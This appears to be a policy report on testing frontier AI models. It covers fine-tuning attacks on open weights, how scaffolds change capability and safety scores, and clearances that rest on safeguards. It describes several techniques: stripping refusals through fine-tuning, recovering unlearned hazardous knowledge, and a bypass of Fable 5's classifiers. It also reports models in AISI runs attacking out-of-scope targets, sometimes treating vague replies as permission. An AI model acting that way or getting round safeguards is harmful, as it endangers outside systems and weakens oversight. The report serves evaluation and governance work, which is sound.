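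*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that restrictions on open weights miss the underlying weakness, since fine-tuning attacks also work on closed models whose developers sell fine-tuning. The paper is right about the attack, but it omits that these developers can delete the retrained copy and ban the customer if they discover misuse. Developers can do neither once someone has downloaded the weights.

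### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight release, gpt-oss, whose developer reported adversarial fine-tuning tests beforehand. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to know whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

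*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who could not build such a model from scratch but had machine-learning expertise, relevant data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. The team simulated this attacker using OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning system. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to almost zero while preserving general ability. They then trained it further in biology, with access to a web browser, and in hacking, with access to a browser and a command-line terminal.

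In biology, the team compared fine-tuned gpt-oss with a low-refusal version of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged below "High". Fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and lost on the other three. On tests the team ran with SecureBio, a non-profit, it roughly matched o3 on average and scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528, an open Chinese model that also had a browser. It remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill.

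Training improved gpt-oss's hacking less. Wallace and colleagues trained it on 264 competition puzzles and kept the professional-level ones for the final test, where its score rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. No model solved anything in simulated computer networks without hints. The team attributed most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early. They also estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per puzzle to reach 75% on the professional set. Someone searching open-source code in private could make that many tries, but needing so many would probably deter an attacker who has to stay unnoticed on a live system.

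OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached "High" in either area. The results support this and suggest that fine-tuning mainly exposed what the model could already do, since most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. But the model was only narrowly below "High" in biology. The fine-tuned version performed about as well as o3, and by July 2025 OpenAI was treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology.

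### Tampering as a test of hidden ability

Fine-tuning can also show whether a developer has removed an ability or only hidden it. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, that they or others had trained to forget hazardous biology, a process known as unlearning. They attacked each version in 11 ways, five using only prompts and six tampering with the model's weights or internal activity.

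The original model answered 70% of the questions on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology correctly. The most successful kind of unlearning lowered its score to 26%, about what guessing would give. The best prompt attack raised the score only to 28%, but the best tampering attack brought it back to 66%. An evaluator limited to prompts would have cleared a model that still held nearly all of the knowledge.

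The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 versions. The UK AI Security Institute then tried a prompt attack it had kept from the rest of the team, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65. This makes fine-tuning a useful test even for a model that the public can only prompt. If Orrin's evaluators fine-tune Tamarin-2 on hacking and still can't get it to 50%, users with prompts alone probably can't either.

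That inference failed for five versions against the institute's attack, so it is a rule of thumb with a known error rate. All 65 versions also came from one small model that had learned the material before anyone tried to remove it. Recovering such knowledge is probably easier than teaching a skill from scratch, so the experiment is better evidence about hidden abilities than about new ones.

In November 2026 the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI issued guidelines for open releases, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The framework describes simulated tampering as giving tighter upper bounds on what an attacker could extract, but a simulated attack, like any other test, establishes only a lower bound. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that a worst-case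 assessment of open weights requires malicious fine-tuning, but considers it unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a shared set of attacks and scores, so teams can at least compare their results.

Developers would have less to estimate if they could make weights resist retraining. Casper and colleagues report that outside teams have so far broken the best methods for this within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Papers proposing newer methods claim improvements, but *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) notes that each of these papers shows harmful fine-tuning still succeeding.

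Leaving hazardous text out of the original training data works better. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites an experiment in which this made a model more than ten times as resistant as later fixes did. Even so, an attacker may pay only tens of dollars for thousands of training steps, and a model that never learned the material can still use a textbook that someone gives it. OpenAI roughly halved several biology-related datasets for gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues saw no clear effect on its biology scores.

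### How long a worst case stays the worst

OpenAI's argument assumes that its team had data, skill and money at least equal to those of anyone who later uses the weights. Let P(b, t) be the highest score on dangerous tasks that someone with budget b can get out of the weights t years after release. The evaluators measure a single value, P(B, 0), where B is their own budget. For the clearance to hold, however, the following has to be true:

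> P(b, t) < capability threshold, for every attacker's budget b and every t ≥ 0

Suppose the evaluators spend $2 million on training, and the cost of the same training halves every year (both figures are invented). After three years, an attacker can repeat their work for $250,000, or buy eight times as much training for $2 million. After five years, repeating the work costs $62,500.

Eight times as much training would matter most if scores rose steeply with effort, and Wallace and colleagues found little sign that they do. In hacking, none of the extra methods they tried added more than four points. OpenAI's team was probably also more skilled than most attackers, who lack its training system. The assumption is weakest on data. The team called its training sets small and incomplete, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and it used only basic tools. A hostile intelligence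 service may already have better examples. Training data also become easier to produce as models improve, because people can use a strong model to generate material for training a weaker one, as the team did with o3 in biology.

Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of user, from ordinary people with off-the-shelf tools to organisations with a developer's resources. They point out that one strong team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone to download. The typical user's lack of skill is therefore no protection. Tse and colleagues want developers to judge open weights by what a well-resourced actor could extract, and to set the capability threshold lower than for a closed model.

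They also ask for new tests after any material change to the training data, training methods, architecture, tools or mode of release. Such a requirement can stop the release of the next version. If a model whose weights are already public turns out to be dangerous, the remaining remedies are measures outside the model, such as better network defences or checks on DNA orders.

Widening access in stages lets a developer learn more before publishing a model's weights, which is irreversible. Z.AI first gave its GLM-5.3 model to vetted security partners, then offered it more widely through a hosted service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This account comes from the framework Z.AI helped write, so it isn't independent. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), by Thinking Machines, the developer of the open model Inkling, recommends much the same course, with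 each release as open as the evidence supports.

A fine-tuning service could be one of the stages before the weights are released. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer using it this way would leave customers' data unrestricted in order to see what people do with the model. The developer would probably catch some misuse, but an attacker who knew the release was planned could wait for it.

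### Comparison with models already available

Another defence of open release, which doesn't depend on predicting attackers, is that publishing a model adds little danger if people can already download a similar one, whatever a worst-case test shows. Wallace and colleagues gave the comparison with existing open models more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a developer can do little once the weights are out. They found that on most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, the US government's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, also found in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, though it advised the government to prepare to monitor and act.

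It is hard to compare gpt-oss fairly with other models. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably underrated those models and overstated what gpt-oss added. That error makes a release decision more cautious. The comparison with o3 understates the risk, because OpenAI can patch o3, retire it or ban people who misuse it, so an open model with the same scores is more dangerous. Test scores also leave out indirect effects. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that attackers may use an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

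Each release also raises the baseline for the next. Suppose the best open model scores 50% on a hazardous test, the capability threshold is 60%, and each developer allows itself to exceed the best available model by up to 3 points. Four companies then release models in turn, scoring 53%, 56%, 59% and 62%. No company added more than 3 points, but the last model is over the threshold, and nobody can reverse any of the four releases. Wallace and colleagues warn of this drift and ask developers to consider absolute risk as well. In practice, that requires a ceiling that doesn't rise as new models are released.

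Developers released open models in quick succession in 2026. Thinking Machines had published Inkling and a smaller version by the end of July, and in August Meta released Muse Glimmer, which beat two comparable open models on general benchmarks, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2*. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that American developers publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, once those models pass independent risk evaluations, in return for protection from antitrust law. The evaluations would keep competition from pushing developers toward riskier releases only if the pass mark stayed the same regardless of what competitors released.

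The closed frontier is no safer as a baseline for judging open models. Tse and colleagues recommend only light measures for open models well below it. But OpenAI has judged its closed model Astra "Critical" for hacking, so an open model could be well behind Astra and still be over the "High" threshold. Tse and colleagues' framework would have to rely on its absolute red lines to identify such a model, because comparing the model with the frontier would not reveal the risk. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an estimate that open models trail closed ones by six months to a year. If that lag holds, an open model could match Astra between March and September 2027.

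### Repeating the attack a year later

Experiments could settle much of this disagreement. OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, so independent teams could now attack it with the data, tools and prices of late 2026 and compare their scores with the original ones. Gpt-oss is easier to re-examine than a closed model because anyone can download it, although OpenAI kept its own fine-tuned versions private.

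The teams would have to set several budgets in advance, perhaps $1,000, $30,000 and $1 million, to show how steeply ability rises with spending. Giving the rival open models the same training would provide a comparison that Wallace and colleagues lacked the capacity to make. The teams would also need to run the original tests unchanged alongside newer ones, because otherwise a higher score could come from either a stronger attack or an easier test.

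If a year of progress added 2 points, developers could reasonably trust a worst-case test with a modest safety margin. If it added 15, the 11 points Orrin left for hacking would not last a year, and a developer planning an open release would need a margin that covered every year people might use the weights. One repeat would not settle the figure for all models, since gpt-oss had already had extensive reinforcement learning and other models may have more room to improve. Repeats on several models would let developers base the margin on measurements instead of judgement. The teams would have to work in secure facilities and keep the retrained weights private, because a successful attack produces the dangerous model that the clearance was meant to rule out.

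## Whether new scaffolds and agentic systems require a new test

Orrin Labs, the invented developer, built its 2,000-step agent on the same Tamarin-2 weights that its evaluators had tested with 50 steps. If nearly all of a model's ability comes from its weights, Orrin could test once with a strong scaffold and apply the result to every later product. If scaffolds add much ability, each new agentic system needs its own test. Experiments published in 2026 give some support to both views, because the effect of changing the scaffold ranged from almost nothing to 28 points or more, depending on the model and the task.

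### How a scaffold adds ability

Tools let a model hand over work it does badly, such as long arithmetic, and check work it does fairly well. Checking matters most on long tasks. If a task has 50 steps and the model gets each one right 98% of the time, it finishes without an error in 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, of attempts. If it can use a terminal to run its code and repair half of its mistakes, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole task about 61% of the time.

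Memory lets a model work with more text than it can take in at once. The scaffold saves notes and files, then gives the model the relevant ones when it needs them. Some scaffolds keep these notes between sessions.

Repeated attempts help when there is a way to tell which one succeeded. An attacker trying to break into a computer can see whether an attempt worked, but nobody can tell whether a laboratory protocol works until someone tries it. Repetition therefore probably helps more with hacking than with biology.

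**Several agents** can divide a job, work on the parts at the same time and criticise each other's answers.

*AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) gave early estimates of such gains, expressing each as the increase in training compute that would have improved the model equally. Most of the enhancements it reviewed were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some more than twentyfold. These estimates are weak evidence of the size of scaffold gains today, because they were drawn from other teams' published results and some of the enhancements included fine-tuning. But they show why a re-testing trigger based on a fourfold increase in training compute, like the one Anthropic once used, also needed a clause covering improvements made after training.

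### One model in different scaffolds

The most direct comparison comes from an independent researcher. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that requires browsing, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Each model attempted each question three times in each of three scaffolds:

- a simple loop, known as ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting;
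- a team of three roles, where a planner divides the task, an actor carries it out and a rater reviews the progress;
- a plan-first scaffold, where the model writes a complete plan without tools and then follows it from a fresh prompt.

Of 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with the simple-loop scaffold and 84% with the three-role scaffold. Those scores exclude runs that failed because of a connection fault with Anthropic's service. If those runs count as wrong answers, the gap between Opus's best and worst scaffolds falls from 28 points to 14. GPT-5.5's gap on the same questions was 6 points.

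Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. With the faulty runs excluded, this was true of the three Claude models on the easier questions, where the gap between scaffolds was 25 points for the weakest model, 13 for the middle one and 3 for the strongest. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, in the same order. A developer therefore can't assume that scaffolds will matter less as models improve.

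The simple loop had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor, so the 28 points do not measure the arrangement of the loop alone. The two scaffolds with identical tools helped Opus about equally. But Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five models, scored only 23% on the easier questions in the plan-first scaffold, clearly worse than in either of the others. So the order of the steps can matter even when the tools are the same. Starace also ran every model with its extended reasoning mode off, so the results are a poor guide to products that leave it on.

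Coding experiments mostly show smaller effects. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that the choice of scaffold changed a model's pass rate by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest of these differences was clearly more than chance. However, the amount of text the model processed per solved task differed by up to 40 times. This matters for misuse because developers charge by the amount of text, so if two scaffolds have equal pass rates, an attacker using the cheaper one can make many more attempts for the same money.

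*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports a larger gap on SWE-bench Pro, a harder coding benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. The paper also cites a gap of nearly 48 points for one model on a small coding benchmark. Many ordinary design choices can contribute to these gaps, including which earlier messages the model sees, how the software reads its answers, how often it retries and when it stops.

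To decide whether a new scaffold requires a new test, a developer has to compare the scaffold's gain with the safety margin in the existing clearance. In figures collected by *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), changing the scaffold around GPT-4o raised its score from 23.2% to 38.8%. That 15.6-point gain would exceed the 11 points that Orrin left for hacking. A better model usually adds more than a better scaffold, but a new model gets its own test anyway. In the same figures, replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4 in one scaffold raised the score from 49.0% to 73.2%.

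### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games whose rules players must work out without instructions. People can solve all of them. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, and 99.9% on its Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its context. The foundation uses the lower score to compare Astra with other models.

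Both results appeared on the same day for the same model, so the 37-point difference does not reflect progress over time. An evaluator using only the Standard harness would have badly underestimated what Astra could do on this test. If a developer had set an indicative threshold of 80%, the model would have scored well below it with the Standard harness and well above it with the other.

The gap does not show that the harness supplies the ability. Testing that would require running weaker models with equally good context management and seeing whether they improve as much. The gap also does not show that hacking or biology scores would rise by 37 points. Success in these games probably depends more on good context management than answering a single laboratory question does, because a player of an unfamiliar game has to remember what earlier moves did.

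The case supports better testing before release at least as strongly as it supports re-testing afterwards. OpenAI's features already existed at the time of the test. An evaluator who had asked for the developer's best harness would have measured 99.9%, and no later scaffold could have raised that score noticeably.

### Scaffolds and measured safety

A scaffold can also change how a model behaves, and this matters for any clearance that relies partly on refusal training. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, compared six models used directly with the same models in three scaffolds. The tests covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them), and whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. Across 60,112 scored answers, the share judged safe was:

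| Configuration | Safe answers | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Direct use | 75.9% | |
| Reasoning-and-acting loop | 75.1% | −0.8 points |
| Agent with a critic | 75.0% | −0.8 points |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 points |

In map-reduce, the model divides a question into parts, answers each part separately and combines the answers. Gringras traced part of the drop to lost information. Most questions were multiple-choice, but the calls that answered the parts almost never received the answer options. When Gringras put the options back for a sample of questions, four of the five models tested recovered 40% to 91% of their losses, while Llama 4 recovered nothing. Some of the 7.3-point drop therefore reflects a test that no longer worked properly. Still, a product that splits up its instructions could lose a safety rule in the same way.

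The averages also hide large differences between models. On identical sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Llama 4 also refused 94.4% of unsafe requests in direct use but only 83.2% in map-reduce, which is more worrying for a clearance. That is a difference of just 14 answers out of 125, but it would matter to a developer relying on refusals.

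Changing a scaffold's instructions can change test results even when its structure stays the same. In another experiment, Gringras kept the number of calls constant and made the instructions to look for bias more forceful. Mistral Large 2's accuracy on the bias questions fell from 88.7% without a review to 66.7% with the most forceful version. Most of the loss was on questions whose answer was in the passage. An engineer could make such a change by editing a paragraph, so field T of a clearance record has to include the prompts inside the scaffold as well as its tools and step limit.

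Gringras concludes that developers need to test each configuration. The results support this for map-reduce, which breaks up a task and delegates the parts, but less clearly for the other two scaffolds, whose average effects were under one point. The scaffolds were simple, with no outside search, and the experiment did not measure weapons knowledge, hacking or deception. Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the six models tested, and asks an independent team to repeat the work. When Gringras excluded Opus, map-reduce still produced a drop of 5.6 points.

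### Trying again and rewriting the scaffold

Some agents change their own scaffolds while they work, so the system in use can become different from the one tested, even without a product launch. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) argues that developers' rules overlook this because training events trigger most re-assessments. Google DeepMind's framework, for instance, ties an assessment to the end of a post-training run.

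They present Anthropic's fourfold compute trigger as current, but scheduled reports have replaced it, and OpenAI's framework already covers some agentic systems. The gap they describe is therefore narrower than they suggest, but an agent that gains ability gradually between reports could still escape both rules.

Their main argument concerns an agent that revises its own work over many rounds. Let V₀ be the quality of its first draft, B the best quality that it can reach with its present tools, and η₁, η₂ and so on the average gain in each round. If every round brings an improvement, the gains together cannot exceed the distance to the ceiling:

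> η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − V₀

If the first draft passes 60% of the checks and the ceiling is 80%, later rounds can add at most 20 points in total, so the gains must eventually shrink towards zero. An agent might raise the ceiling by rewriting its scaffold, but not by just trying again. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues give the example of an agent stuck on a software test that fails at random. The agent writes a small script that isolates the fault and keeps it, so in later rounds it can check repairs that it could not check before.

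They also assume that each set of weights has a ceiling that no scaffold can raise. Anyone who wants to test a model only once would need to know this ceiling. If Orrin could measure it for Tamarin-2, one result would cover every future scaffold. Nobody has measured such a ceiling, and the claim that an agent can raise B by rewriting its own scaffold is also an untested assumption.

Their experiment kept the agent's tools the same throughout, so it does not compare scaffolds either. They gave a stronger and a weaker Claude model 55 software faults to repair, with four rounds per run, and varied the feedback each model received on its previous attempt. Over 1,650 runs, the stronger model solved 85 to 89% of the tasks and the weaker one 44 to 49%, counting a task as solved if at least 60% of its tests passed. The choice of model explained about half of the variation, while the type of feedback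 had no detectable effect. But the study had only an 11% chance of detecting a feedback effect of the size observed. The result shows that the choice of model mattered more than the wording of the feedback, but not whether it matters more than a change of tools.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues have designed, but not run, an experiment that would add abilities to one model's scaffold in stages: no tools, then permission to run tests, then code search, then the ability to write and keep tools. At each stage, researchers would count how many tasks the agent solves at least once in many attempts. If, with more attempts, the count leveled off at the same number in every scaffold, auditing the model alone would miss nothing on those tasks. If it rose with each new ability, or kept rising while the agent wrote its own tools, testing the model in a weaker scaffold would not be enough.

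### METR's elicitation guidelines

A developer can avoid some re-testing if the original test allows for later improvements in scaffolding. METR's elicitation guidelines aim to estimate what abilities moderate further work would bring out in a model, without requiring evaluators to do all of that work first. Evaluators start with the best available scaffold, which must include at least a command line, written reasoning and a way to manage long tasks. They practise on one set of tasks, keep another for the final score, and sort the failures into three kinds.

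| Kind of failure | Example | What evaluators do in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A bug cuts off the instructions, or the model refuses | Fix it and run the task again, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Leave it as a failure, after honest attempts to fix such problems in practice |
| Trade-off | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget | Treat it as spurious, or fix it in practice and accept what remains |

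This could change Tamarin-2's result considerably. The model solved 37 of 120 hacking tasks. Suppose a reviewer reads the 83 failures and finds that a crashing code tool caused 12 of them. A later scaffold would use a working tool. If Orrin counts those 12 as successes, the score rises from 31% to 41%, and the gap to the indicative threshold of 50% shrinks from 19 points to 9.

At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that any safety margin they used is large enough. METR wants others to check both declarations later by having another team try to beat the score and comparing the forecast with what agents achieve. It describes the guidelines as informed guesses. When it wrote them, it had not yet run a full evaluation this way or shown that the three kinds of failure behave as it expects.

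### How large a margin for later scaffolds

A safety margin stands in for scaffolds that nobody has built yet. The clearance survives a later scaffold as long as

> tested score + gain from the later scaffold < indicative threshold

It is difficult to choose how large a gain to assume. Percentage-point gains on one benchmark don't transfer easily to another, because a model that scores 95% has little room to improve. Comparing odds, the number of successes for each failure, roughly allows for this. Moving from the standard scaffold to Claude Code multiplied Opus 4.5's odds by about 1.5. The same factor would take Tamarin-2 from 31% to 40%. If its true score were 39%, the top of its error range, it would rise to 48%, just under the threshold. The largest gap in Starace's experiment was a factor of about 4 in the odds, which would take Tamarin-2 from 31% to 65%, far beyond any margin that Orrin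 left.

Nobody knows whether such factors carry over from office questions or software repairs to hacking. The gap between good and bad scaffolds also overstates the margin for an evaluator who started with a good one. That margin should cover the gain from the best scaffold at the time of the test to the best one available before the clearance expires. METR's later checks would provide this figure if evaluators published them. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that the science is too immature to specify precisely how large the buffer should be.

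A margin also covers only gains in the ability that the evaluators measured. For example, a wider margin on the hacking score would not guard against costly mistakes by an agent with access to payments.

### Which changes call for a new test

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which concerns outside evaluators working inside AI companies, suggests agreeing on triggers for re-testing in advance. It lists more computation at the time of use, more tools, and changes to an agent's permissions or to the monitoring of its work. It also lists serious incidents, but these may trigger a new test only after someone has been harmed. The experiments and arguments above suggest concentrating on four kinds of change.

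| Change to the scaffold | Why the old result may no longer hold | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| New permissions, such as payments or access to live systems | The same error does more damage, even if ability is unchanged | Unauthorised and mistaken actions, in a copy of the real setting |
| Memory that lasts between sessions | A planted or mistaken note can influence later work | Behaviour after many sessions, including some with hostile content |
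| Power to rewrite tools, prompts or tests | The system in use is no longer the one that evaluators saw | The range of changes it can make, and versions it has already changed |
| Many agents or divided tasks | Safety instructions may not reach every agent, and harm can come from many small steps | Refusals and monitoring across the whole group |

For the third row, Pu and colleagues describe an experiment with a system that could revise both an agent and its own method of improving that agent. Researchers planted benchmark tasks that used self-signed security certificates, which browsers normally distrust. The system added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless, unrelated tasks, even after further development on a clean benchmark. A test of the first version could not have found the instruction, because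 the system had not yet added it. For such systems, a clearance should state what the agent may rewrite, and evaluators should re-test saved versions at intervals.

The case for testing groups of agents depends more on how they behave than on what they can do. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues pooled the answers of 30 agents from one model family, and a majority of them failed on 23 of the 55 tasks. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so voting among them did not help. Other ways of combining agents might do better, and a large group can still work quickly or split a harmful project among enough agents to escape notice.

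The practical objection is that developers cannot test every product. A scaffold with ten optional features has 1,024 possible configurations. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that a light round of automated tests takes at least a week, and at one week each, a single team would need almost 20 years to test them all. Customers with programmatic access also build scaffolds that the developer never sees. A rule requiring a full test of each scaffold would either stop companies from selling that access or lead them to file test reports that nobody reads.

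This is a good argument against a full test for every change. It is weaker against a short screening test, since Orrin already has 120 hacking tasks that software can score. The screen needs several attempts per task. With one attempt per task before and after a change, chance can move Tamarin-2's score by as much as 12 points in either direction, so Orrin could not recognise a gain of 5 points. With ten attempts per task, the range falls to about 4 points. Orrin could then reserve full evaluations for changes that show a real gain on the screen or belong to one of the four kinds in the table.

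Customers' scaffolds are harder to cover. Orrin can limit running time and tool use on its own servers, but a customer can get around these limits by saving the work and starting a new session, or by running the tools elsewhere. For these customers, Orrin has to rely on a strong original test, a margin above the result and regular trials of new agent frameworks.

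## How far a clearance can rest on safeguards

A strong original test with a margin for later scaffolds can clear a model only if the model's score stays below the threshold. OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking but still released it, reasoning that safeguards would stop people from using its most dangerous capabilities.

An inability clearance rests on the claim that a model cannot do the harm even without safeguards, whereas a safeguards clearance rests on the claim that the model could do the harm but refusal training, classifiers, account checks and monitoring will prevent it. AISI published a template for the inability argument and then, in May 2025, an example safety case for safeguards against misuse.

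A clearance that rests on safeguards can lapse within hours if someone finds a way around a classifier, an engineer changes a setting, or a thief copies the weights and runs them without the classifier. The developer would not see test scores rise beforehand, because the model had the ability all along. A clearance that rests on the model's inability lapses when someone draws more capability out of the model, and a developer that re-tests regularly may see scores rise before that happens.

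### Why evaluators test with safeguards off and on

| Safeguards during the test | Evaluators cannot get the dangerous result | Evaluators get it |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Supports an inability clearance, if they tried hard enough | The release has to rest on safeguards; the result gives no success rate for the public product |
| On | Supports a safeguards clearance against attackers no better than the evaluators | The clearance fails for that harm until the developer repairs the safeguard and tests it again |

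Developers need to test a model both with its safety classifier on and with it off. If the protected model gives no help with a weapon, the model may be incapable of helping or the classifier may have stopped it, and only a test with the classifier off can distinguish the two.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave government testers versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded. The testers could develop an attack on an unprotected version and then adapt it to better-protected ones. The unprotected versions also helped them measure how harmful an answer was, which matters because a bypass that yields useless answers does little damage. When the testers found a general way around the classifiers, Anthropic redesigned its safeguards, since a patch would have closed only that route.

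Developers can also test one layer at a time. OpenAI ran the attack prompts in Astra's system card against the model alone, without the classifiers that screen its public traffic. The scores measure refusal training, so we can't tell from them whether the whole product is safe.

Switching safeguards off makes the test itself more dangerous. OpenAI turned off its production safeguards for the evaluation in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI later tested those safeguards against the incident and believes they would have prevented it. That is useful evidence, though it comes from the developer and concerns an attack OpenAI already knew about. In AISI's own incident, agents took 19 actions against outsiders in 10 of the 122 runs of one cyber challenge. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions,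 and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two with its cyber classifiers disabled. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that AISI had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities.

### GPT-6 Astra with its classifiers off

AISI tested Astra before its public release, in a simulation, with the cyber classifiers switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the results that AISI published in September. Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through software that the target relies on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. The targets were outside the scope of the task. With its conditions attached, the finding is:

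> A pre-release GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber classifiers off and in AISI's simulation, completed an out-of-scope supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs.

A claim that omits any of those phrases goes beyond what AISI measured. The rate also depends on details of the scaffold. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. When AISI changed the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, complete attacks still happened, but only occasionally. AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation, because a model that notices signs of a simulation may behave differently outside one.

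The result supports the conclusion that Astra's own restraint is not enough and that other protections are needed. It doesn't show how often the public version would attack anyone. AISI noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour, but evaluators would have to repeat the runs with the classifiers on to measure how often they succeed.

In December AISI reported a more alarming result from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no planted route in. The models had to take control of the network's research systems. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. If runs are independent, 12 successes in 12 runs put the 95% lower limit on GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate at 0.05^(1/12),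 or about 78%, in that network under those conditions.

The test conditions favoured the models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had disabled the safeguards, nobody was defending the network in real time, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned, in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. Even so, the result rules out an inability clearance for these models, so any protection the public has from them must come from safeguards and its own defences.

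### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

An instructive case of a safeguards clearance began in April 2026, when Anthropic shared a model named Mythos with a limited group of companies and institutions, warning that it was too good at finding software flaws to distribute more widely. On 9 June it released a newer model in two forms. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the public version, Fable 5, would not respond to certain queries about cybersecurity and biology, and that Anthropic was also offering Mythos 5, the same model without some of those safeguards.

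| Field | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| M: version | The same underlying model | The same underlying model |
| U: users | The general public | Selected members of Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for cyber defence |
| S: safeguards | Classifiers that send risky requests to a weaker model, Opus 4.8 | Fewer |
| What has to stay true | The classifiers work | The chosen users are trustworthy and keep their accounts secure |

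Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

On 12 June, three days after the release, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* calls this the first time the administration had ordered an AI company to restrict access to a model.

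The administration cited national security, fearing that hostile actors could bypass the safeguards and reach the model's full hacking ability. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports, from anonymous sources only, that officials may have worried about a group linked to China. The order fit the fault poorly because it restricted field U when the problem was in field S. A bypass works equally well for an American criminal, and the order made the model unavailable to everyone only because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality.

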